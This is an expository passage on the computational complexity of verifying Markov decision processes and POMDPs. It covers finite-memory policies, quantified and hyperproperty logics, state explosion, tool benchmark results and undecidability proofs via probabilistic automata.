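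Even with these thresholds, a policy may need infinite memory. In an example adapted from Brázdil and colleagues, a red lamp and a green lamp are both on. In each round, the policy picks one lamp to protect. With probability 3/4 the other lamp goes out briefly, and with probability 1/4 both stay on. The specification is that, with probability 1, whenever a lamp is on, it has a positive chance of staying on forever.

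No finite-memory policy satisfies this. Under such a policy, the process is a finite Markov chain, so a run eventually enters a set of states that it keeps revisiting. At least one lamp goes out somewhere in that set, so it keeps going out with probability 1. Whenever that lamp is on, its chance of staying on forever is therefore 0.

A policy with an unbounded counter succeeds:

1. It sets the counter to 1 and protects the red lamp.
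2. It adds 1 whenever the green lamp goes out and subtracts 1 whenever both lamps stay on.
3. If the counter reaches 0, it resets the counter to 1 and protects the green lamp in the same way, and so on.

Starting from 1, the counter reaches 0 with probability 1/3, so the policy protects the red lamp forever with probability 2/3. Whenever the green lamp is on, both lamps may stay on for enough rounds to bring the counter to 0, after which the policy may protect the green lamp forever.

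If the unprotected lamp went out with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4, the counter would reach 0 with probability 1 and this policy would fail. So, unlike in qualitative LTL verification, the exact probabilities can matter even though the formula contains only the thresholds 0 and 1.

The problem is undecidable for arbitrary thresholds. Brázdil and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it is Σ¹₁-complete, which makes it much harder than the halting problem. A program can confirm every yes answer to the halting problem by running the given computation until it stops, but no program can confirm all the yes answers or all the no answers to this problem.

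Restricting the policy's memory makes the problem decidable again. Brázdil and colleagues report that finding a memoryless deterministic policy is NP-complete, and that finding a memoryless randomized policy is in PSPACE. If no memoryless policy exists, a policy with memory might still satisfy the specification.

### Quantifiers over moments

LTL cannot express that a holds at every second step, starting with the first, if a may or may not hold at the other steps. Quantified LTL can, because it allows extra labels. The formula ∃x φ is true for a run if there is some way of marking its moments with a new label x that makes φ true. The property becomes

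∃x (x ∧ G (x ↔ X ¬x) ∧ G (x → a)),

where x marks every second step.

Piribauer, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Quantified Linear Temporal Logic over Probabilistic Systems*, measure complexity by the number of blocks of quantifiers at the front of the formula. For instance, ∃x ∃y is one block and ∃x ∀y is two. On MDPs, verifying formulas with k blocks is complete for (k + 1)-fold exponential time. Formulas with one block have the same complexity as LTL, and each further alternation between ∃ and ∀ adds an exponential.

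To handle ∃x, the algorithm deletes x from the letters that the automaton reads. This makes the choice of where x is true nondeterministic, but it adds no states, and the automaton for an LTL formula is already nondeterministic. Switching from ∃ to ∀ requires an automaton for the negated property, which can be exponentially larger. On Markov chains, even the first block of quantifiers raises the complexity from PSPACE to EXPSPACE.

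Piribauer and colleagues use this logic to detect specifications that hold vacuously. For example, "every request is eventually granted" holds in any model in which no request is ever sent. Their check replaces "is eventually granted" with an arbitrary label x and tests whether the formula still holds for every choice of x. If it does, the specification holds whether or not requests are granted. The check needs only one block of quantifiers, so on MDPs it has the same complexity as LTL verification.

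### Properties of the whole distribution

A fleet of identical robots may have to keep at least a tenth of its members at the charging station at every step. This requirement constrains the fleet's distribution over states, so one robot's run is not enough to check it.

The question is hard even when the policy is fixed. In a finite Markov chain, the share of robots in a given state follows a linear recurrence, meaning that each new value is a fixed linear combination of a fixed number of earlier values. The Fibonacci numbers, for example, satisfy u(n + 2) = u(n + 1) + u(n). The Positivity problem is to decide whether a given sequence of this kind ever becomes negative. Subtracting one tenth from the robots' share gives such a sequence, which becomes negative exactly when the share falls below one tenth.

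If the share settles clearly above or below one tenth, checking finitely many steps is enough. The problem is harder when the share approaches one tenth in smaller and smaller swings, because any later swing might cross that value.

Nobody knows whether the Positivity problem is decidable. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) explains that an algorithm for even order-6 recurrences, where each value depends on the previous six, would mean a major breakthrough in number theory. The related Skolem problem, whether such a sequence ever equals 0, reduces to Positivity and is also open in general. *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2023) connects both problems to Markov chains that settle into a single long-run distribution, so the difficulty remains even for these chains.

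*Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Tsai, Phalakarn et al., 2025) distinguishes between probability as the chance of a random event and probability as the fraction of a population that moves in a certain way. Either meaning can apply to the policy's choices and, separately, to the outcomes of actions, which gives four versions of the same MDP.

In a small example, action a leads to state T with probability 0.5, and action b does so with probability 0.1. The policy chooses a with weight 0.4 and b with weight 0.6. The last column gives the complexity of deciding whether some policy reaches a target set with probability above a threshold. The target is a set of states in the first row and a set of distributions in the others.

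| Policy's choice | Outcome | After one step | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance | chance | The agent is in T with probability 0.26 | polynomial time |
| chance | fraction | Half the population is in T with probability 0.4, and a tenth with probability 0.6 | undecidable |
| fraction | chance | The whole population is in T with probability 0.05 | #P-hard |
| fraction | fraction | Exactly 26% of the population is in T | at least as hard as Skolem |

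Tsai and colleagues illustrate the second row with an examination board that picks one set of problems for all candidates. The choice may be random, but the board knows what fraction of candidates will get each grade. The third row describes a gambler who divides money among several games, each with one random result. That problem is #P-hard even if the MDP has only one action.

A requirement can also concern how spread out the distribution is. For a drug moving through the body, the MDP describes a single molecule, but doctors can measure only the concentrations. In *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) study policies that keep the distribution's entropy low, so that most of its mass stays in a few states. They prove that finding the lowest achievable bound is NP-hard. Even approximating it to within a certain fixed error in polynomial time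 would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider unlikely.

### Comparing different runs

Suppose a system receives secret and public inputs and produces a public output. The requirement that an observer learn nothing about the secret is a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs to one another. Even an output that looks harmless by itself can reveal something about the secret if it occurs more often with one secret than with another.

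Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, express this requirement with conditional probabilities. With h for the secret input, l for the public input and o for the output, the formula is

P (G (P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]))) = 1.

The square brackets mean "given the history so far". So at every step, once the public history is known, the secret history must not change the probability of the next output.

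Carelli and Finkbeiner prove that checking arbitrary formulas of their logic is undecidable, even on Markov chains, where there is no policy to choose. They construct a chain that produces random letters and updates a hidden state according to each letter. The condition fixes the sequence of letters, so the conditional probability is the probability that a probabilistic automaton accepts that sequence. Deciding whether the automaton accepts some sequence with probability above 1/2 is known to be undecidable.

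The secrecy formula is much easier because it only tests whether probabilities are equal. For formulas that test equality or compare a probability with 1, Carelli and Finkbeiner give a polynomial-time algorithm based on linear algebra. If the formula compares probabilities only with 0 and 1 but may nest these comparisons freely, the problem is decidable, but their algorithm's running time is a tower of exponentials that grows with the nesting.

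Model checking MDPs is also undecidable for HyperPCTL and PHL, two earlier logics for probabilistic hyperproperties. Gerlach and colleagues avoid this by restricting specifications to comparisons between the probabilities of events, such as reaching a particular state. Once the policies are fixed, an algorithm can compute each probability separately on the original model. HyperPCTL and PHL can also compare two runs step by step, which requires a model that runs two copies of the system side by side.

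One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, which is to toss the coin twice, return the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the probability of heads can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, the two outcomes may not be equally likely. The verification algorithm confirms that their probabilities differ by at most 0.1 under every policy for choosing the biases. In the worst case, the first toss of each pair has probability 0.61 of heads and the second 0.59, so the method returns heads with probability about 0.521 and tails with probability about 0.479.

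To check this, the algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to heads and −1 to tails and computes the highest and lowest expected total reward. The same method can find a policy that makes the two probabilities exactly equal. If one policy has a positive expected total and another has a negative one, a suitable random choice between them has an expected total of 0.

Such comparisons can also detect faults that ordinary specifications miss. In a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon, processes in a ring pass tokens to random neighbours, and tokens that meet merge until only one remains. If one process is broken and never passes tokens on, the ring still ends up with a single token with probability 1, so the usual specification holds. Gerlach and colleagues also require that neighbouring processes have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often. The broken ring violates this requirement because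 only the broken process holds a token infinitely often.

Deciding whether m target sets can all be reached with equal probability takes polynomial time if each set may have its own policy, but is PSPACE-hard if the same policy must be used for all of them. If a single policy must reach the same target with equal probability from m different starting states, the problem is NP-complete.

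## How large a model can be checked when its states are generated by a program?

The polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs take a full list of states as input. Engineers usually write a program with variables, and a tool generates the states from it. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 possible positions, so five robots have 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, joint positions, and every further robot multiplies the number by 100. A program with n binary variables can generate up to 2^n states. This exponential growth is called the state explosion.

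The five-robot model is too large for most computers. One position takes 7 bits, so a joint position fits into 5 bytes and the list of states takes 50 gigabytes. Value iteration also stores an 8-byte number for each state, which adds 80 gigabytes. If each robot can move in four directions, every state has 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions, and the model has about 10¹³ state-action pairs.

A problem's complexity class can depend on whether the input lists the states or generates them. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can achieve. Checking its formulas takes polynomial time if the input lists all states, but is EXPTIME-complete if the input is a program in a simple modelling language.

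### Evaluating a plan and finding one

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) compares the two ways of writing down an MDP. Its example is a child who wants to build a sand castle. The model has two binary variables, "moat" and "castle", and two actions. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat with probability 1/2. For each action, the program contains one decision tree per variable, which determines the variable's new value. With n variables, these trees can stay small even though there are 2^n states.

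A plan, in their sense, is a policy whose description is at most about as long as the program. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a moat with probability 3/4 when building starts, so it succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. Evaluating all eight lists of three actions shows that the best is to build three times, which succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)³, or about 0.578. A plan that loops, digging until there is a moat, building, and starting again after a failure, succeeds with probability 1.

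Two complexity classes, PP and NP^PP, describe how hard it is to evaluate and find plans without loops. A problem is in PP if some polynomial-time algorithm with coin tosses answers yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when yes is correct. A typical PP-complete problem is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. A problem is in NP^PP if an algorithm can solve it by guessing a short certificate and checking it with a PP computation. A typical NP^PP-complete problem is whether, given a formula and a number k, one can set the first k variables so that more than half of the ways to set the others satisfy the formula.

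The table shows the complexity of reaching a goal with probability above a given threshold.

| Question | States listed | States generated |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given plan without loops succeed? | within P | PP-complete |
| Does some short plan without loops succeed? | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Does a given plan with loops succeed? | within P | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some short plan with loops succeed? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
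| Does any policy succeed within polynomially many steps? | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any policy succeed, with no limit on steps? | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Evaluating a plan without loops is in PP because an algorithm can simulate the plan by tossing coins for one variable at a time, without listing the states. It is PP-hard because a plan can set n variables by coin tosses and then check whether they satisfy a formula. If the plan chooses the first k variables and coins set the rest, finding a good plan becomes the NP^PP-complete problem above.

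The hardness comes from values very close to the threshold. Adding or removing one satisfying assignment changes the probability by only 2^(−n), which simulation can't detect in reasonable time. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, about 18,500 simulated runs are enough for 95% confidence, regardless of how many states the program generates.

A loop can run for exponentially many steps, for example by counting through all values of n bits, so simulation may no longer finish in polynomial time. Evaluating the plan still takes only polynomial memory. Finding a plan with loops also takes only polynomial memory, because an algorithm can go through all short plans one by one.

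If the policy's size is unlimited, the best action can depend on every earlier coin toss, so a table of the policy's choices may be exponentially long, too long to guess as a certificate. If the number of steps is polynomial, however, an algorithm can explore the possible runs one at a time and store only the current one, which keeps the problem in PSPACE.

Without a limit on steps, one can generate all 2^n states and solve the linear program in exponential time. Littman proved in 1997 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. The hardness is plausible because the program's variables can hold the tape of an alternating machine with polynomial memory. The policy and the coin tosses make the machine's two kinds of choices, as in the 2EXPTIME proof, but the model itself updates the tape, so random tests are unnecessary. This is the only row of the table whose right-hand entry provably rules out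 a polynomial-time algorithm.

Requiring a short plan makes the search harder when the states are listed, because the best policy overall is easy to compute but may not fit the size limit. When a program generates the states, the same requirement makes the search easier or leaves it in PSPACE. Littman and colleagues consider short plans the more practical question, since knowing that a plan exists is of little use if it is too large to write down.

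Generating the states doesn't always make a problem harder. Suppose a plan fixes the actions but only partly fixes their order, and its value is the average over all permitted orders. Evaluating the plan is PP-complete whether the states are listed explicitly or generated by a program, since even a short plan can have exponentially many orders.

### Why there is no third exponential

LTL verification takes doubly exponential time when the states are listed, and a program can generate exponentially many states. One might expect the two to combine into a triple exponential, but they don't. For a formula f and a program with n binary variables, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's bound becomes, for some constant c,

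(2^n)² · 2^(2^(c|f|)) = 2^(2n + 2^(c|f|)).

The exponent 2n + 2^(c|f|) is singly exponential in the combined length of the program and formula, so the whole expression is doubly exponential. The automaton depends on the formula alone, and the number of states only multiplies its size.

With 30 variables, a formula of five symbols and c = 1, the bound is 2⁹². Adding one variable raises it to 2⁹⁴, while adding one symbol raises it to 2¹²⁴. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete because a program can list the states of an explicit model one by one with only a modest increase in length.

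For a fixed formula, however, the time needed for checking rises from polynomial to exponential. A short requirement that is quick to check on a list of states can therefore be slow to check on a program.

Checking a fixed policy with a short description avoids this increase in complexity class. The algorithm for the resulting Markov chain uses memory that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of states, which is about n² for 2^n states and therefore still polynomial. Deciding whether the policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 is therefore PSPACE-complete whether the chain's states are listed explicitly or generated by a program.

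### What tools can build

Most verification tools, including Storm, the Modest Toolset and Momba, first generate and store every state that the program can reach. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm's Python interface, which covers modelling, checking and extracting policies.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of QComp 2023, a friendly competition between verification tools. One category measured how long three tools took to build complete models for 229 benchmarks from a public collection. The tests had a 30-minute limit and ran on a computer with 16 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory.

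No tool produced a model for 25 of the benchmarks, because of the time limit or unsupported features. Storm's standard engine built models for 202 of the other 204, or 88% of all 229 benchmarks. The Modest Toolset built 194 and Momba built 159. Most of their failures came from language features they didn't support, and only a handful were timeouts.

The Modest Toolset's engine was almost always the fastest of those that used a single core. An experimental engine in Momba that used all the cores was faster than every other engine on the larger models, and on average 9.1 times as fast as its single-core version. A ninefold speed-up allows only about three more binary variables in the same time, because each one can double the number of states.

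Memory use also depends on the engine. Storm packs the variables of a state into as few bits as possible, while Momba's original engine uses at least 16 bytes per variable. With one position variable per robot, that engine would need at least 800 gigabytes for the five-robot states instead of 50.

QComp 2023 provides little evidence of how much computation temporal logic requires in practice, because its LTL category included a description of the available tools but no experiments. It did include experiments on 66 benchmarks with several objectives, 20 with long-run average rewards, and 16 stochastic games.

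### What tools can solve

After building the model, a tool still has to compute the probabilities. Hartmanns and colleagues ran their main comparison on 80 instances, about half of them reachability problems and the rest expected rewards. Each run had four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. They counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the true value.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
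|---|---|---|---|
| Interval iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration, Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration, Modest Toolset | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Policy iteration in exact arithmetic, Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Value iteration in exact arithmetic, Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Linear programming in exact arithmetic, Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

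Linear programming, the polynomial-time method, performs worse than methods that can take exponential time. The rows aren't fully comparable, though, because the figure for exact policy iteration includes an optimisation that splits the model into strongly connected components and solves them one at a time, starting with those that lead to no others. Without it, exact policy iteration solved only 27 instances. Linear programming also improves with such preprocessing and with more processor cores.

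The ranking of the algorithms depends on the benchmarks. Hartmanns and colleagues also tested 200 models from an application that monitors a running system and estimates its current risk. Value iteration converges slowly on these models because they contain many transitions back to the initial state. Policy iteration and linear programming clearly did better. Storing the states in a random order also made value iteration two to eight times slower. The researchers recommend trying a few different configurations when checking a particular model.

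The tools can also give wrong answers on small models. Hartmanns and colleagues extended Haddad and Monmege's chain with an action that jumps towards the ends, where it reaches the target with probability 1/2. The best policy mostly avoids jumping and succeeds with probability 2/3. With default settings, Gurobi is accurate up to 37 states but reports about 1/2 on longer chains. Policy iteration in floating-point arithmetic fails in the same way beyond 41 states. Exact arithmetic gives the right answer but takes longer.

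The high success rates in the table also reflect how the benchmarks were chosen. From the public collection, Hartmanns and colleagues kept only instances for which both Storm and the Modest Toolset could build the model within five minutes. For the set of 80, they also required that at least one algorithm take more than five seconds and at least one finish correctly in under two minutes. These filters are reasonable for comparing algorithms, since instances that are too easy or too hard for all of them reveal no differences. But every instance in the set was therefore known to be solvable, so 77 out of 80 is not an estimate of the chance that a new system can be checked.

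The public collection probably has a similar bias. Most of its models have adjustable parameters, such as the number of processes, and people who publish a case study have a reason to pick values that their tool can handle. A model of five robots might enter such a collection as two robots on a small grid. QComp's 88% is therefore probably too high for systems designed without verification in mind.

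### Decision diagrams

Reachability on generated models is EXPTIME-complete, so no technique can be fast on all of them. Each technique that makes larger models manageable relies on a particular regularity in the model.

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states without listing them. It is a graph in which each node tests one binary variable and has one edge for 0 and one for 1. Following the edges that match a state's values leads to a final node, which shows whether the state is in the set. The diagram stores identical parts of the graph only once. A variant with numbers at the final nodes can store transition probabilities.

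The set of states in which two 20-bit words, x and y, are equal has 2²⁰ members, about a million. A decision diagram that tests the bits in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on can compare one pair at a time, which takes three nodes per pair, or 60 in total. A diagram that tests all of x before any of y needs a separate node for each value of x, so it has more than a million nodes. Decision diagrams therefore work well when variables that depend on each other can be close together in the order. Finding a good order can be difficult.

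Decision diagrams are also compact only when the same few numbers recur throughout the model. Transition probabilities can meet this condition, but during value iteration the states may take on millions of different values, and the diagram needs a separate terminal node for each.

QComp tested a Storm engine that builds the state space with decision diagrams and then converts it into an explicit list. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this engine helps only on larger models, and even there it was rarely faster than the Modest Toolset's conventional engine. It ran out of memory on four benchmarks. But the test required an explicit list at the end, which removes the main advantage of the diagrams. A tool that keeps the whole computation in diagrams might handle models whose lists are too large for memory.

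### Symmetry and independent steps

If the five robots are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which robot is where, only how many are in each cell. The number of states then falls from 10¹⁰ to

(104 × 103 × 102 × 101 × 100) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 91,962,520.

The saving is greater when there are many components with few states each. A hundred identical machines, each on or off, have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, but the number of machines that are on can take only 101 values.

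The specification also has to be symmetric, treating all robots alike, as "some robot reaches the dock" does. If the specification is "robot 3 reaches the dock", the model has to track robot 3 separately, which raises the number of states to about 442 million. Differences in the robots' batteries or tasks would also break the symmetry.

A more general method, bisimulation minimisation, merges states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. In Hartmanns and colleagues' experiments, finding these groups almost always took more time than it saved. Another reduction, which worked better, skips states from which the process is certain to reach one particular later state within a bounded number of steps, whatever the policy. In many of the benchmark models these states far outnumber the others, and the reduction made many of the models much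 faster to solve, although one fewer was solved overall than without it.

Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of steps that don't affect each other. If ten processes each take one independent step, the steps can happen in 10! orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. When the order makes no difference to the specification, it is enough to check one order, which has 11 states. Probabilistic models need stricter conditions than ordinary ones, because a policy could use the outcome of one process's coin toss to decide which process moves next. Prototypes achieved large reductions on some models, but according to Hartmanns and colleagues, no widely used probabilistic model checker offers the method.

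### Exploring only part of the model

A tool can also avoid generating most of the states. It simulates runs from the initial state, stores the states it reaches, and keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's value, as in interval iteration. States it hasn't reached have the bounds 0 and 1. The tool stops when the bounds at the initial state are close enough. The tool PET uses this method.

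Suppose a delivery robot has a repair procedure with a billion states, and the chance of ever entering it is at most one in a million under every policy. The tool can compute the robot's highest probability of success to within one millionth without generating any of those states. This is precise enough to determine whether that probability is at least 0.95, unless the true value is extremely close to 0.95. If the requirement is instead that the probability of losing the cargo is below one in a billion, an error of up to one millionth is too large, and the tool has to explore the repair procedure.

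Partial exploration thus requires a small set of states that the process rarely leaves, or bounds tight enough to rule out the actions that lead elsewhere. Hartmanns and colleagues cite comparisons in which partial exploration speeds up verification on some models and slows it down on others. If the five robots wander over the whole grid, their probability spreads across billions of joint positions and no small set exists. Symmetry would still reduce that model by a factor of about 109 if the robots are interchangeable.

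## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole state?

In the models so far, the policy always had access to the current state. A real agent often has only its sensor readings. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy receives an observation after each step instead of the new state. The transition function δ(s, a) assigns a probability to each pair (o, s′) of an observation and a next state, and the policy chooses each action based only on past actions and observations.

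Finding the best policy becomes much harder in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the agent cannot see the whole state. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target, or even approximate it. Checking a given finite-memory policy is still possible, because fixing such a policy turns a finite POMDP into a finite Markov chain.

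### Beliefs

Suppose the robot stands in front of two closed doors. The goal is behind one and a crash behind the other, with equal probability. The robot can open a door or listen. Listening produces the reading "left" or "right", which names the goal's door with probability 0.8. (This is a variant of the tiger problem, a standard benchmark.)

The robot's belief is the probability distribution over states, given everything it has done and observed. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, give the update rule. After action a and observation o, the belief b becomes

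b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · δ(s, a)(o, s′) / N,

where the sum runs over all states s, and N is the total probability of observing o, which makes the new values sum to 1. After one "left", the robot believes with probability 0.8 that the goal is on the left. After two it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.941, and after three it is 0.985. A "right" cancels a "left". If "left" has come up k times more often than "right", the odds are 4^k to 1. Since k can be any whole number, two possible positions of the goal give infinitely many beliefs.

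The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict what comes next. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, but the linear program for that MDP may need infinitely many variables.

The example also has no best policy. If the robot listens until one door leads by k readings and then opens that door, it succeeds with probability 4^k/(4^k + 1). This probability approaches 1 as k grows, but no policy reaches 1, and a robot that listens forever never reaches the goal. In a finite MDP with visible states, by contrast, some memoryless policy always attains the highest reachability probability. The value of a POMDP is the smallest number that no policy's probability of success exceeds, which is 1 in this example.

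### A limited number of steps

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether some policy for a POMDP achieves a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is written in unary. Polynomial memory is enough, as with generated models, because an algorithm can explore one history at a time.

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) outlines the hardness proof. The proof starts from a formula such as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ that makes all the clauses true". Deciding whether such formulas hold is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the corresponding POMDP, chance secretly picks one clause. Then, in the order the variables appear, the agent sets the "there is" variables and coin tosses that the agent can see set the "for every" variables. The agent wins if the secret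 clause is true.

Each state records only the secret clause, the next variable and whether the clause is already true, so the model stays small. Because the agent doesn't know the clause, it can win with probability 1 only by making every clause true, however the coins land. If the two clauses are "x" and "not x", the agent wins half the time, whereas it would always win if it could see the secret clause.

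Bovy and colleagues also compare what the agent gets to see:

| Observation | Finding a policy for a limited horizon |
|---|---|
| The whole state | polynomial time |
| Either the whole state or nothing, at random | NP-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Anything | PSPACE-complete |

Verification is easier when the agent observes nothing than when it observes part of the state, because a blind policy is a list of actions, which can serve as a short certificate. A policy that uses observations may need a different continuation for every observation history.

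### How a blind policy encodes a computation

The undecidability proofs for unlimited horizons use probabilistic automata. These are finite automata in which each letter leads to a random next state, so each word is accepted with some probability. If we read the letters as actions, such an automaton is a POMDP without observations, and a word is a blind policy. Adding a "stop" action that leads to the target from accepting states and to a dead end from all others turns acceptance into reachability.

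Consider an automaton with two states, 0 and 1. When it reads a bit, it stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the state named by the bit. If x is the probability of being in state 1, reading bit b changes x to (x + b)/2. Starting from state 0, the word 110 gives 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, and the digits after the point are the bits of the word in reverse. An automaton with only two states can therefore store a word of any length in the digits of a probability.

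One proof uses this to solve Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about tiles that each have a word on top and a word below. The question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string above and below. For example, placing a/ab before ba/a spells "aba" on both lines. The puzzle is undecidable in general, because one can design tiles whose only matching rows spell out a halting computation of a given program.

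The automaton has one letter per tile and works as follows:

1. A hidden coin toss decides whether the automaton tracks the top string or the bottom string. It writes a as 10 and b as 11, so different strings give different numbers. Let these numbers be x for the top and y for the bottom.
2. It accepts in state 1 if it tracked the top and in state 0 if it tracked the bottom. The probability of acceptance is p = x/2 + (1 − y)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the strings match.
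3. A larger automaton runs two independent copies and accepts if exactly one of them does. This has probability 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − (x − y)²/2, which is 1/2 for a match and less for any other row.

To handle "above 1/2" instead of "at least 1/2", the construction adds a tiny extra chance of acceptance. This extra chance shrinks with every tile, fast enough to stay below the loss from any mismatch, so only matching rows have an acceptance probability above 1/2. An algorithm for the threshold question would therefore solve the tile puzzle. The proof that Carelli and Finkbeiner's logic for comparing runs is undecidable uses a related question about probabilistic automata.

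### Approximation fails too

In this proof, a long row with a small mismatch has an acceptance probability just below 1/2, which leaves open whether an approximation is possible. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that it is not, building on earlier work by Condon and Lipton.

That work relies on a coin game that *Probabilistic Automata* credits to Freivalds. The game lets a machine with few states test whether a word contains as many a's as b's. Say the machine reads the word and tosses 20 coins for each a and 20 for each b. It records a success for a if all the coins tossed for a's show heads, and a success for b if all the coins tossed for b's do. If the word has equal numbers of a's and b's, the two successes are equally likely. With even one extra a, a success for b is about a million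 times as likely as a success for a. The machine repeats the game until it has recorded ten successes, and reports a difference if all ten are for the same letter. It is wrong once in 512 times when the numbers are equal, and at most about once in 100,000 times when they are unequal. The steps of a computation can be encoded in a word using such counts, and the word has to repeat the whole computation many times because successes are rare.

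*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) states that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can always tell whether some word is accepted with probability at least 1 − ε or every word is accepted with probability at most ε, even if we know that one of the two holds. An algorithm that answers 0.5 for every POMDP is never off by more than 0.5, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed error.

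It is also undecidable whether the value is exactly 1, as it is for the two doors. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved this in *Probabilistic Automata On Finite Words* (2010). This is a separate result because even a good approximation couldn't distinguish a value of 1 from one slightly below. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) shows that the problem remains undecidable even if only one transition is random.

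Some objectives can still be approximated when the agent cannot see the whole state. Discounted reward is one, because late rewards hardly count. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues report that an algorithm can also approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of states forever. A designer can therefore estimate how safe the best controller for a POMDP could be, but no algorithm can estimate how likely the worst controller is to crash.

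We can easily get an upper bound on a POMDP's highest crash probability by letting the policy see the state. The model is then an MDP again, and its highest crash probability is at least as high as that of the POMDP. The bound may be very loose. If the robot at the doors could not listen, every policy that opens a door would crash with probability 0.5, but the bound would be 1. The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute tighter upper and lower bounds for POMDPs, though there is no general guarantee that the two converge.

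### Limiting the policy's memory

Verification is easier in some cases when the question is only whether a specification can be met with probability 1. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs. For other temporal properties, the complexity depends on whether the policy may use infinite memory.

Suppose that opening the wrong door only means a repair, and that the goal is placed at random again after each opening. The robot must open doors infinitely often but be wrong only finitely often. In round n, it can listen until it has heard one reading n more times than the other. The chance of a mistake is then 1/(4^n + 1). The expected number of mistakes over all rounds is finite, about 0.28, so the mistakes stop with probability 1. A policy with finite memory can't keep raising the lead it waits for, so its chance of a mistake never falls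 below some fixed positive number. If it keeps opening doors, it keeps making mistakes.

Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a controller must have finite memory to be built at all, and they classify the problems accordingly:

| Some policy satisfies | Any memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| G F a with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| F G a with probability 1 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
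| G F a with positive probability | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| F G a with positive probability | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Either, with a threshold between 0 and 1 | undecidable | undecidable |

If any finite-memory policy works for F G a, then one with at most 2^(6n) modes does, where n is the number of states. For ten states, this bound is 2^60 modes, and some POMDPs do need exponentially many.

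Restricting policies to finite memory doesn't make the problem in the last row decidable, because the undecidability proof needs only policies that play a finite word and then stop, which take one mode per letter. It helps to fix a limit on the number of modes in advance.

Suppose the robot passes two junctions that look the same, and must turn left at the first and right at the second. It can always succeed with two modes. A one-mode policy must behave identically at both junctions, so it fails if it is deterministic. If it turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A one-mode policy can therefore succeed with probability at least 0.2 if and only if some real number p between 0 and 1 satisfies p(1 − p) ≥ 0.2.

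The same translation works for any POMDP and any number of modes k. The first step is to build a model with k copies of each state, so that a memoryless policy on the new model corresponds to a k-mode policy on the original. The unknown action probabilities then become variables in a system of polynomial equations and inequalities that expresses the requirement. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) reports that finding such a policy is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of this kind has a solution in real numbers. The complexity of that problem lies between NP and PSPACE.

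If the k-mode policy is deterministic, an algorithm can guess it and check it, and the problem is NP-complete, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). The value-1 question also becomes decidable when the number of modes is fixed. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that deciding whether such policies can reach the target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete.

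### States that reveal themselves

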